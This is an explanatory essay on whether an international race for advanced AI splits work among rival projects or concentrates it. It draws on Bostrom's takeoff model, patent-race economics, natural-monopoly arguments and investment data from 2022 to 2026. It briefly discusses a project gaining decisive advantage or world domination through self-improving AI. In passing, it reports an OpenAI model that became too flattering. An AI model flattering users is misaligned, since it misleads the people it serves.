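# Will an international race for advanced AI divide the work among rival projects or gather it into one?

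## What does it mean for a race to split the work on advanced AI?

In an international race for advanced AI, governments, companies and investors in several countries compete to build the most capable AI systems first. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, though writers differ on the exact threshold. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) requires common sense and an ability to learn, reason and plan across many fields.

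Suppose a company in one country publicly demonstrates a system that can do most of the work of the company's research staff. Within weeks, a foreign government sets up a national programme, investors who had ignored the field look for something to invest in, and engineers in neighbouring industries apply for jobs. The new money, talent and hardware can go to the company that made the breakthrough, to rivals a few months behind it, or to newly founded projects. Where they go affects how fast the best system improves and how many comparable systems are built.

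Here, a project is an organisation, or a group under one command, that builds the most capable AI systems with its own staff, chips and secrets. A secret military programme could be a project, but a university group that adjusts somebody else's published model is not. The leading project is the one with the most capable system at a given time, whether or not that system is public. This matters because investors and ministers react to what they can see, so a surge of money may go to the most famous project while another has a better system that it has not announced.

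Fragmentation is the division of a field's resources among more projects. Centralisation is the combination of several projects into one, through a merger, a government order or a treaty. The resources are mainly money, skilled people and chips. The most important measure of chips is research compute, the computing power a project spends on improving its models rather than serving customers. A firm with a huge number of chips and users may have less research compute than a smaller rival with no product. Whatever the division, some knowledge reaches rivals through publication, open models, imitation, staff moves or theft, and this knowledge is called spillover.

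### Between countries and within them

The work can be split between countries and among projects within a country, and one kind of split can grow while the other shrinks. Suppose country A has five competing firms and country B has none. B then starts a national programme, and A's government, alarmed, merges its five firms to compete with it. That leaves two projects instead of five, so the work is less fragmented, but it is now split between two countries.

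An early case of a split between countries came in the 1980s. Japan launched its Fifth-Generation Computer Systems Project, a well-funded partnership of state and industry that aimed to far surpass existing computers and provide a platform for AI. Bostrom recounts that several other countries then decided to invest in AI too. The Japanese announcement increased the world's total effort, partly by prompting similar projects in the United States and Europe. Those projects missed their goals, as did the Japanese one.

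Governments also have very different powers over projects at home and projects abroad. Bostrom expects a state to try to nationalise any project on its territory that looks close to a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field). A state cannot nationalise a project abroad, so it would have to resort to means such as espionage, bribery, threats or conquest, or else negotiate a joint project. Each member of a joint project has reason to fear that the others will use the shared insights in covert programmes of their own.

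### Bostrom's equation

*Letter from Utopia*, Fitch's interview with Bostrom, starts by defining superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how long it would take to get from human level to that point. He calls this takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The idea that it might be fast goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine better than any person at all such work could therefore design a better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

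Bostrom puts the speed of the climb into one equation:

*Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort people or machines apply to making a system more intelligent, weighted by its quality, so ten good engineers count for more than ten poor ones. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement requires. Bostrom concedes that the equation stays qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. It still implies that doubling the skilled effort on a system doubles its rate of improvement if recalcitrance stays constant, and less than doubles it if the easy improvements have already been made.

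He then breaks optimization power, O, into its sources:

*O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)*

The terms stand for the work the AI does on itself, the work the project does on it, and the work everyone else contributes, from university computer scientists to the chip industry. At first O(system) is small. The other two vary considerably from case to case. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, brought a very large share of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos, but most projects employ only a small share of the people who could contribute. Even such a project may do more for its system than the whole outside world does, because most outsiders are working on something else.

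Crossover is the point after which most of a system's improvement comes from the system itself, so that O(system) > O(project) + O(world), where O is optimization power. Beyond it, each gain in capability adds to the effort behind the next. If recalcitrance is a constant, k, and the system supplies all the optimization power by applying its whole intelligence, I, to improving itself, then dI/dt = I/k, and intelligence grows exponentially.

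Bostrom's other example produces faster growth. Outside effort is a constant, c, and recalcitrance is 1/I, so it falls as the system's intelligence, I, rises. This gives dI/dt = cI, and intelligence doubles every 18 months. Once the system's own effort is added, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. From crossover, where I equals c, the next doubling takes 7.5 months and a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months. Bostrom offers both examples only as illustrations, and the second depends heavily on recalcitrance continuing to fall.

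A faster takeoff widens the gap in capability that a given head start creates between projects. A lead of a few months matters little if the takeoff lasts thirty years, but it may decide the race if the takeoff lasts a week. Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for complete world domination, and he considers that a serious possibility even when the takeoff is not fast. The project might use this advantage to set up a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be an AI, a state or a coalition. But it might not. Bostrom suggests that the United States may have been in a position to gain such an advantage when it alone had nuclear weapons, and it did not create a singleton. Writers call an outcome unipolar if one project or system dominates and multipolar if several hold comparable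 power.

### Where the new effort goes

Before crossover, people still do most of the work. Once an approach shows promise and draws attention during this period, Bostrom expects its researchers to work harder, the project to recruit more of them, and more money to go into computing power. Effort could rise most steeply if human-level AI takes the world by surprise, since a small research project might then become the focus of intense effort across the globe. He adds that "some of those efforts might be channeled into competing projects", but does not estimate how much.

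On the next page he says that a promising project may attract investment, which raises O(project). If its achievements are public, O(world) may also rise, because general interest in machine intelligence grows and "various powers scramble to get in on the game". He concludes that the total effort applied to a system will probably increase as the system becomes more capable. He adds in an endnote that this holds only if recalcitrance does not look so high that it discourages investors or sends them to another project.

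The difficulty lies in O(world), which Bostrom defines in another endnote as the part of the world's optimization power that goes into improving *the system in question*. He sets it at about zero for a completely isolated project. On that definition, a foreign power that joins the race by building its own system adds to the leader's total only through spillover, such as papers the leader's staff can read or open models they can study.

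Competition may even hurt a little. In discussing emulations (software copies of human minds), Bostrom notes that competing investors would bid up the price of computing power, whereas a project that alone had mastered the technology might pay less because it would be the dominant buyer.

"Optimization power" can refer to the effort of the whole field or to the effort behind one project's system, and the case for a fast takeoff by the leader depends on the effort behind the leader's own system. A surge of attention can raise the field's effort much more than the leader's. As a hypothetical example, if the field's effort rises from 10 units to 100 while the leading project's share falls from 50% to 20%, the field's effort grows tenfold but the leader's grows only fourfold, from 5 units to 20.

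| | Before the surge | After the surge | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field | 10 | 100 | 10 times |
| Leading project | 5 | 20 | 4 times |
| All other projects together | 5 | 80 | 16 times |

The leader's growth is the field's growth multiplied by the ratio of the leader's new share to its old one: 10 × (20 ÷ 50) = 4. If recalcitrance has not changed and nothing spills over, the leader's system improves four times as fast as before. Using the field's tenfold rise in Bostrom's equation would overstate the speed-up by a factor of two and a half.

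The leader's effort has still grown fourfold, and with the field up tenfold, its share would have to fall below 5% before its effort shrank. But it has 30 units fewer than the 50 it would have had at its old share. It also began with as much effort as all its competitors combined and now has only a quarter as much as they do. How the competitors' 80 units are divided matters too. One challenger with all 80 has four times the leader's effort and should overtake it before long, while forty challengers with two units each probably won't unless they pool their results. Bostrom thinks a crowd of serious contenders is unlikely in any case, since only a handful of groups usually pursue one specific technological goal with enough resources to matter. He observes that plenty of people design T-shirts on their own, but few firms develop the next generation of graphics cards.

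Spillover narrows the gap between the two readings. If a quarter of the rivals' work reached the leader in usable form, the leader's effective effort would rise 6.4-fold, from 6.25 units to 40. If all of it did, the leader would get the full tenfold increase, and its rivals would also benefit from the leader's work. Then the division into projects would hardly affect the speed of progress, and no project would have much of a lead.

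Splitting the work also shifts the crossover, a consequence Bostrom does not work out. A system reaches crossover when it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, so a system with 20 units of human effort crosses over at a lower level of capability than one with 100. It also approaches that level more slowly. Whether the smaller project reaches crossover before or after the larger one would depends on how recalcitrance changes along the way, which nobody knows.

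### Can one project come to rival everyone else?

Even a surge that went entirely to the leader might not carry it to crossover. In *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the researcher Katja Grace (2014) agreed that interest in a project would increase the effort behind it. But she wrote that this is a long way from showing that the project will grow until it rivals the rest of the world in producing the things it needs. She noted that "Optimization power applied to different projects increases all the time and this doesn't happen." For one project to take over, either the growth in effort has to be unusually large or crossover has to be unusually near, and she found the chapter too qualitative to establish either. She considered Bostrom's case insufficient but did not claim that his conclusion was false.

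She used Google to illustrate crossover. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves 0.05% of their time, and the next round of improvements arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Gains that small take a very long time to add up. For a 10% gain in its products to make Google's staff nearly 10% more productive, Google would have to supply almost everything they rely on, including ways to organise their meals and their thoughts. An AI that does AI research is a better candidate for crossover than a search engine, since research is a large part of what an AI project uses. The project would still have to get chips, electricity and buildings from outside until the AI could provide those as well.

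Grace also looked for evidence on whether attention speeds up a technology. Funding for renewable energy in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose steeply in the early 1980s, after the 1979 oil crisis and President Carter's energy policies. The measures of technical progress she found showed surprisingly little relation to the funding, and some followed an almost straight line through the period. This is only one example, which she had not examined further, and research on solar cells may respond to money differently from research on AI. But it suggests that even a field's total effort can be a poor guide to how fast it advances.

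In a comment the following week under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), she argues that before crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A leading project that relies less on its own staff relies more on outside work, which its rivals can often use too.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said a small project could come to rival everyone else, without growing faster than they do, if the value of resources suddenly changed. If the capacity for AI research abruptly went from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90%. He thought this was not too likely, and it works only if hardly anyone sees the change coming. A public race makes such a surprise less likely, because governments and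 investors who expect AI to matter will already be bidding for the same chips and researchers.

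## Why would a race produce several projects, and what pushes them to merge?

A race tends to produce several projects when the prize is large enough to pay for several. Suppose advanced AI will earn R over some period, after the costs of serving customers. Each project must spend C before it earns anything, and the projects share R equally. With N projects, each earns R/N, so all of them at least break even if N is no larger than R/C. If R is $600 billion and C is $150 billion, four projects can break even. A fifth would cut each share to $120 billion, and all five would lose money.

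Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that a second project has reason to enter if revenue is more than double the cost of training, because half the revenue would still cover its costs.

The number of projects falls when costs rise or when the leader takes most of the revenue. If total revenue is R, each project costs C, and the leader's share of revenue is s, the others share (1 − s)R. That can pay for (1 − s)R/C more projects, rounded down.

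| Revenue (R) | Cost per project (C) | How revenue divides | Projects that can break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $150 billion | Equally | 4 |
| $600 billion | $200 billion | Equally | 3 |
| $600 billion | $300 billion | Equally | 2 |
| $600 billion | $150 billion | Leader takes 60% | 2 |
| $600 billion | $150 billion | Leader takes 80% | 1 |
| $1,200 billion | $300 billion | Equally | 4 |

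In the last row, the market and the cost of competing both double, so there is still room for only four projects. A surge of interest does not by itself make room for more. The calculation also assumes that R is fixed, but an extra competitor often drives prices down. If a fourth project set off a price war that reduced R to $450 billion, only three could survive.

### What divides the work

A government may pay for an AI project that will never break even. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, developers in the United States and China make the overwhelming majority of leading models. A country that relies on foreign AI is exposed to price rises, service interruptions, export controls and selective access to the best systems. It also earns little of the profit from developing these systems. A government worried about this may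 want its own project even if a foreign system is cheaper and better.

A state project does not always increase the number of projects, though. Suppose one joins the four private projects in the example and sells to the same customers. Each of the five now loses $30 billion. The state can cover its project's loss, but the private firms cannot bear theirs forever, and once one of them leaves, there are four projects again.

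Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, also doubt that state-funded entrants would do especially well. Companies already compete fiercely for engineers and advanced chips, and Meta has reportedly offered pay packages of $100 million to hire people from rivals. A government unwilling to match such sums would mostly displace private investment. A country can become less dependent more cheaply by running an open model on domestic machines, which gives it some control over its AI but does not add a project at the leading edge.

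Researchers who command that kind of pay can also take their experience to an investor and start a firm. In 2017 Google looked like the obvious future monopolist. It had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and it had plenty of money and computers. But according to Goldstein and Salib, outside investors helped OpenAI and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, overtake it. A surge of attention makes it easier to start a firm, because investors who missed the chance to back the leader look for another company to fund.

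Researchers also have a reason to leave the leading project if they think its approach is a dead end. Goldstein and Salib point out that leading experts disagree deeply about the way forward. They argue that the only way to find out who is right is to let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail.

Knowledge spills over from leading developers to their rivals, which makes it cheaper to catch up than to lead and so divides the work among several projects. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a considerably better model, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out similar costs, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for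 the discovery.

There are two reasons to expect lower-cost followers to keep appearing. First, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. Second, performance rises slowly with computing power, and doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. A project content to be slightly worse than the leader can therefore spend far less. But if the takeoff is fast, a company six months behind still competes for customers but may not be able to compete for AGI.

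Antitrust law keeps apart projects that would otherwise have good reason to combine. In the example, a single project earns all $600 billion and makes a $450 billion profit, while two projects make $150 billion each. The incumbent loses $300 billion if a rival enters, but the rival gains only $150 billion. Both would be better off if the incumbent paid the rival $200 billion to stay out. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that under certain conditions a monopolist profits from pre-empting potential competitors, which allows the monopoly to persist.

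Competition authorities can block a merger or a deal of this kind, and Forethought cites legal pressure against monopolies as one reason to expect more than one project. Competition law is less help to a rival that has run out of money. Some proposed regulation would even favour a single firm. Goldstein and Salib explain that under utility regulation, the state allows or encourages one company to dominate and then controls its prices and quality.

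### Why too many projects may enter

The four projects in the first example together spend $600 billion and earn $600 billion, so they make no profit overall. One project could have earned the same revenue for $150 billion. Economists have studied this kind of waste in models of patent races, where firms compete to make an invention first.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumed that the firms are identical and that each makes its whole investment at the start. Each firm's completion date is random, and investing more makes an early date more likely, though with diminishing returns beyond some point. The dates are independent, so no firm learns from another. The first to finish wins a fixed prize, and the others get nothing.

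If each of n firms succeeds at an average rate of h per year, the expected wait for the first success is 1/(nh) years. Loury found that each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, but the invention still arrives sooner on average. Each firm in this result brings its own money, so total spending can rise as more enter. The result therefore does not show that dividing a fixed budget speeds up the work.

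A simplified version shows why too many projects enter. Suppose each project spends a fixed $150 billion and then succeeds at an average rate of once in ten years. The winner receives $600 billion on the day it succeeds, and everyone discounts future money at 5% a year. With n projects, the prize is worth 600 × 0.1n ÷ (0.1n + 0.05) billion dollars today, and each project has an equal chance of winning it.

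| Projects | Expected wait | Prize's value today | Expected profit per project | Combined expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | $400 billion | $250 billion | $250 billion |
| 2 | 5 years | $480 billion | $90 billion | $180 billion |
| 3 | 3 years 4 months | $514 billion | $21 billion | $64 billion |
| 4 | 2 years 6 months | $533 billion | −$17 billion | −$67 billion |

Three projects enter, although total profit would be highest with only one. The third expects to receive $171 billion before costs. Only $34 billion of that comes from success arriving sooner, and the other $137 billion comes out of what the first two would otherwise expect. The third has no reason to count their loss, so it enters.

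Loury found two kinds of waste. Each firm spends more than would be best for all the firms together, however many rivals there are, and too many firms enter. If returns to spending diminish from the first dollar, firms never stop entering, because a tiny investment always has a positive expected profit. If a project must reach some minimum scale, firms keep entering until expected profits fall to zero, and their number is finite.

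Dasgupta and Stiglitz likewise found that competition in research may produce more innovation than is best for society. In their model, firms may do research too fast and choose projects whose results are too predictable. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* describes a similar balance, in which some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance that somebody succeeds, but competing firms may duplicate too much.

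The problem also arises outside races with a single winner. In *Free entry and social inefficiency*, Mankiw and Whinston (1986) studied ordinary markets in which each firm must pay a set-up cost. They found that too many firms tend to enter when entrants take sales from existing firms (the "business-stealing effect") and prices stay above the cost of producing another unit. In their simplest example, firms choose how much to produce and face a straight-line demand curve. The best number of firms (N*) and the number that enter (Nₑ) then satisfy (Nₑ + 1)² = (N* + 1)³. If three firms would be best, seven enter, and if eight would be best, twenty-six do.

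Their result can reverse when firms sell different products. An entrant with a different product benefits customers in ways it cannot fully charge for, so too few firms may enter. AI companies sell somewhat different products, and some customers pay for more than one.

Whether a race for AGI has too many projects also depends on how much success is worth to everyone else. Loury's comparison treats the prize as equal to the public benefit. In the example above, the third project would be worth its cost if success were worth more than about $2.6 trillion to society. AI might well be worth that much, or it might do damage that its developers never pay for. Loury's assumptions also fit AI badly, because followers can win customers without finishing first and a new project's discoveries may help its rivals. That help would make an extra project more useful than it is in his model.

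### What gathers the work

Forethought expects pressure towards fewer projects as training runs need more money, chips and energy. How much this discourages new projects depends on whether costs rise faster than revenue.

The supply of chips and electricity can limit the number of projects, however much money investors have. If suppliers can deliver enough chips for only three projects at the leading scale, a fourth investor can bid up the price but can start a project of that size only if one of the three gives up its chips. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main chips for AI, in 2023, and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. New chip factories and data centres take a long time to build, and data centres also need grid connections.

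A newcomer may have to rent computers from a company that is also its competitor. Many large technology firms own both cloud services and AI models, so they can favour their own projects or bundle AI with products that customers already use. The OECD adds that these large firms may cope better than smaller rivals with rising energy costs and disrupted supplies.

Users can also reinforce a lead. Customers generate data that a company can use to improve its model, and a better model attracts more customers. Goldstein and Salib think this loop now matters little, because companies increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method depends more on well-designed problems and virtual environments than on records of users' conversations. Too much training on users' preferences can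 even make a model worse, as happened when one of OpenAI's models became too flattering.

This answers the argument about data well, but not the one about revenue. A project with more customers can afford more research compute however it trains its models. Those customers may stay out of habit or because switching is difficult, but so far this has not kept any project in the lead for long. The OECD finds that models offering the best quality for their price usually hold that position for only a few months. Its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

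### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI has the features of a natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost per answer falls as the number of customers grows.

On this definition, the first example is a natural monopoly. One project could serve everyone for $150 billion plus running costs, while four would spend $600 billion plus the same running costs, though all four can still break even. Forethought concedes that a single project might be most efficient even when revenue is double the cost, but argues that markets do not always reach the most efficient arrangement. Competition might also produce enough innovation to justify the extra spending. Hadshar and Davidson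 conclude that economies of scale point to "fewer but not necessarily one project".

Their reply holds only if competition leaves enough revenue to share. Goldstein and Salib describe a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls in the world. If someone built a second, the two owners would cut prices to the cost of making each ball, and neither would recover the cost of building a factory. In a similar example from Mankiw and Whinston, two sellers of identical goods would always undercut each other and both lose money, however small the set-up cost, so only one enters. Even if R is large under monopoly, it may not be large with two projects.

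AI companies have some protection from such a price war because their products differ. One model may be better at mathematics and another at writing code. Limited capacity also protects them, since a firm without enough chips to serve the whole market has to leave some customers to its rivals. A chip shortage can therefore help existing rivals survive, while also keeping a new project out.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs are small compared with the market. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and they put OpenAI's annual cost of answering users at perhaps $5 billion and its expected revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion. Those figures would leave $8 billion, enough for eight such training runs. Eight is a generous estimate of how many projects the market could support, because a company in a race must also pay for experiments, staff and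 the next model. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies run at a significant loss, which they attribute mainly to investment in research and growth.

Cheap copying is a further problem for Goldstein and Salib's case. The faster others can copy a system, the less time its developer has to earn back the cost. Goldstein and Salib welcome a short period of high profits, which they think rewards innovation without letting a monopoly settle in. They also imagine a future in which four leading AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion a year and a profit margin of 1%, which gives each a profit of $100 billion. If the next system cost $150 billion and had to be funded from these profits, one year's profit would not be enough for any of them. A state, or a company with large profits elsewhere, might then be the only one able to continue.

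The case against a natural monopoly is strongest for general-purpose models, the market they chose to study. They set aside chips and cloud computing, which they agree look substantially more concentrated. Even for models, they describe a frontier with roughly four firms, which is consistent with Forethought's view that economies of scale reduce the number of projects but not necessarily to one. Scale alone would leave a single project only if costs outgrew revenue, competition eliminated profits, or the leader took nearly everything.

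### Security as a reason to merge

A government may want fewer projects, even if the market would support several, because each one has systems that a foreign power could break into. A single break-in may be enough to steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Forethought expects a single American project to have more money for security than any of several smaller ones, and to have closer access to the government's best protection.

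A merged project would also be a more attractive target, and attacks on it might start earlier. It could have more staff and buildings to protect if it grew larger than the separate projects combined. Governments can improve security without a merger, for example by requiring strict standards of every company or providing the protection themselves. They can also work with several firms through defence contracts and public-private partnerships, so a large government role does not require a single project.

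Fear of Chinese theft might lead Washington to combine its projects, and Forethought thinks China might respond by combining its own. The two countries' efforts would remain separate even after these domestic mergers.

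## Where did the money, people and chips go when attention to AI surged?

Attention to AI has surged three times since 2022. The first surge followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the second followed DeepSeek's release of R1, a model that reasons step by step, in January 2025. People were more alarmed during the third, in the summer and autumn of 2026, partly because systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos seemed to threaten computer security. New projects started after these surges, but companies already in the race seem to have received most of the new money.

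### After ChatGPT

Imitators arrived within months of the surge in attention. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) uses Epoch AI's counts of new frontier models, which rose from 30 in 2022 to 121 in 2023 and 168 in 2024. "Frontier" is a loose label here, since 121 models cannot all have been near the best.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and former DeepMind and Meta researchers started Mistral in France. In China, established firms such as Baidu and Alibaba released chatbots, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI began work. So many others joined them that the Chinese press wrote of a "war of a hundred models".

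The surge added projects to the industry as a whole but left Google, which ChatGPT threatened, with one fewer. In April 2023 the company merged its two leading research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected a single team backed by Google's computing power to make faster progress.

Microsoft put money into the leader too, agreeing in January 2023 to invest billions more in OpenAI. Amazon and Google put billions into Anthropic and provided the cloud computing it needed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). They backed this rival to OpenAI well before it had many customers. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

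Some researchers left the leading projects to start their own. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, so a count of released models would miss it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs because he doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. His departure is the clearest case of a researcher leaving over a disagreement about how to develop AI.

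Staff have also moved back to the large companies. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a young rival, in March 2024. Several co-founders of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A large company can absorb much of a project this way without buying it.

### After DeepSeek's R1

R1 came from a project that already existed, and anyone could download it. The stock market reacted a week later. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) puts the loss in market value at $589 billion, which was Nvidia's loss alone. Investors seem to have concluded that developers would need fewer chips if good models were cheap to train.

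Developers bought more chips. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years.

R1 also gave other Chinese companies a reason to rely on somebody else's model. Tencent and Baidu added it to their products within weeks, although both had their own models. The start-up 01.AI, which had trained large models itself, began selling services built on DeepSeek's. A firm that only wants a product to sell has less need to catch up with the leader when it can use an open model.

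The number of new frontier models hardly changed in 2025. Akimitsu counts 164, four fewer than in 2024. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American organisations 68. R1 may have improved the standing of Chinese developers, but it did not set off another rise in model releases like the one after ChatGPT.

### The alarm of 2026

In 2026 the largest sums again went to established projects. The Straits Times reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI, raised $86 billion in June by selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own share sale, for which it filed in October, could raise as much as $100 billion. Later estimates of Anthropic's value are less certain. Reuters reported that some unnamed investors had lowered theirs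 from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to release new capabilities more slowly, but spending continued to rise. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Amazon and Microsoft spent $207 billion on AI-related capital projects between July and September, up from $113 billion in the same months of 2025.

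Investors then began to object. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the loss partly to the cost of AI. Days later, American voters overwhelmingly rejected data centres. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported heavy losses among the companies that make chips and networking equipment for data centres.

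More attention can bring opposition as well as money, and companies that must borrow or sell shares are more exposed to that opposition. Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their chips out of current income. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that in the third quarter of 2026, all of the five biggest spenders except Microsoft invested more than their operations brought in. Business Standard reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering an equity deal worth $95 billion. If investors refuse, there may be less money to divide in the next surge.

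### How many developers, and in how many countries?

In January 2024, the OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding. By April 2026 it counted 47, and the number of language models on offer had risen from 22 to 453. The figures start more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so they miss the first rush of entrants.

There are more developers than before, but few of the 47 are building the most capable systems. The OECD also counts the developers that offer the best available quality at a given price, and this group grew from 2 to 8 over three years. Some of these 8 may qualify because their models are cheap, not because they are among the most capable.

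Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of the competitors' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Suppose five firms release two models each. Each firm has 20% of the models, so the index by developer is 5 × 20² = 2,000, which looks fairly dispersed. If three of the firms are in country A and two are in country B, the countries have 60% and 40% of the models, and the index by country is 60² + 40² = 5,200, which looks highly concentrated.

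Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal competitors that would produce the same score. The last column of this table shows this number for several of Akimitsu's figures.

| What the shares measure | Index | Equivalent number of equal competitors |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models by developer, 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| New frontier models by country, 2023 | 2,977 | 3.4 |
| New frontier models by country, 2026 (to July) | 5,539 | 1.8 |
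| Use of models on one platform, by provider, July 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing, by company, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips, by company, 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging, by company, 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |

The index by developer has stayed near 500 while the index by country has risen. Many companies still release models, but more of those companies are in the United States or China.

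The 2026 figure of 5,539 is unreliable because it is based on only 23 models. If each model belongs to one country, the only split that gives this figure is 16 models for one country, 6 for another and 1 for a third. Moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index to 5,198. The data for the full year of 2025 are more reliable. The Chinese and American shares alone give about 4,040, and the other 17 models could add at most 107, so the index was between about 4,040 and 4,147. Concentration by country has clearly risen since 2023, though the 2026 figure may overstate the increase.

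The index of new models also counts a small model that hardly anyone uses as much as the best model in the world, so it doesn't measure how close rivals are in capability. Developers get no extra weight for having more computing power.

On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, Chinese open models handled about 66% of activity in July 2026 and American models about 33%. These figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

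### Who has the money and the chips?

Capital is concentrated in fewer companies than model releases are. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that five companies plan to spend as much as $828 billion combined in 2026.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 26.6% |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | 24.8% |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 20.5% |
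| Meta | up to $145 billion | 17.5% |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion | 10.6% |

The same index is 2,160 for these five companies, the value it would have if 4.6 companies split the spending equally. Worldwide spending is less concentrated because other companies and governments buy chips too. Some of the five companies' spending also goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

SpaceX's share may grow. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing a report in the *Financial Times*, puts the company's planned 2027 spending on the Colossus data centres in Tennessee at $278 billion, more than three times its budget for 2026. Musk's AI project started only in 2023, so a late entrant can reach the largest scale if its owner has enough capital.

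The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it to build AI. Hindustan Times notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic while competing with it. Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists SpaceX's AI business as another of Anthropic's suppliers. Part of the $828 billion will therefore support a project that none of the five companies runs, and when Google builds a data centre, it may be adding to a rival's resources.

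Anthropic's filing shows how much money such a project needs. The company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Its revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $17 billion of it in the third quarter. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal roughly thirteen years of revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it, which would cover about 15% of the commitments. To meet the rest, Anthropic has to keep growing quickly or raise much more money.

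That growth has slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 145% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by about 47% from the second to the third. The company also returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, after making its first operating profit in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

OpenAI is harder to assess because it has put off its share sale until 2027, so there is no comparable filing for 2026. The 2025 revenue forecast that Goldstein and Salib cited for it is nearly three times what Anthropic earned that year. On the 2025 figures, OpenAI and its closest rival, Anthropic, both had far less income than the companies that sell them computing power. Microsoft, for example, made a profit of nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year.

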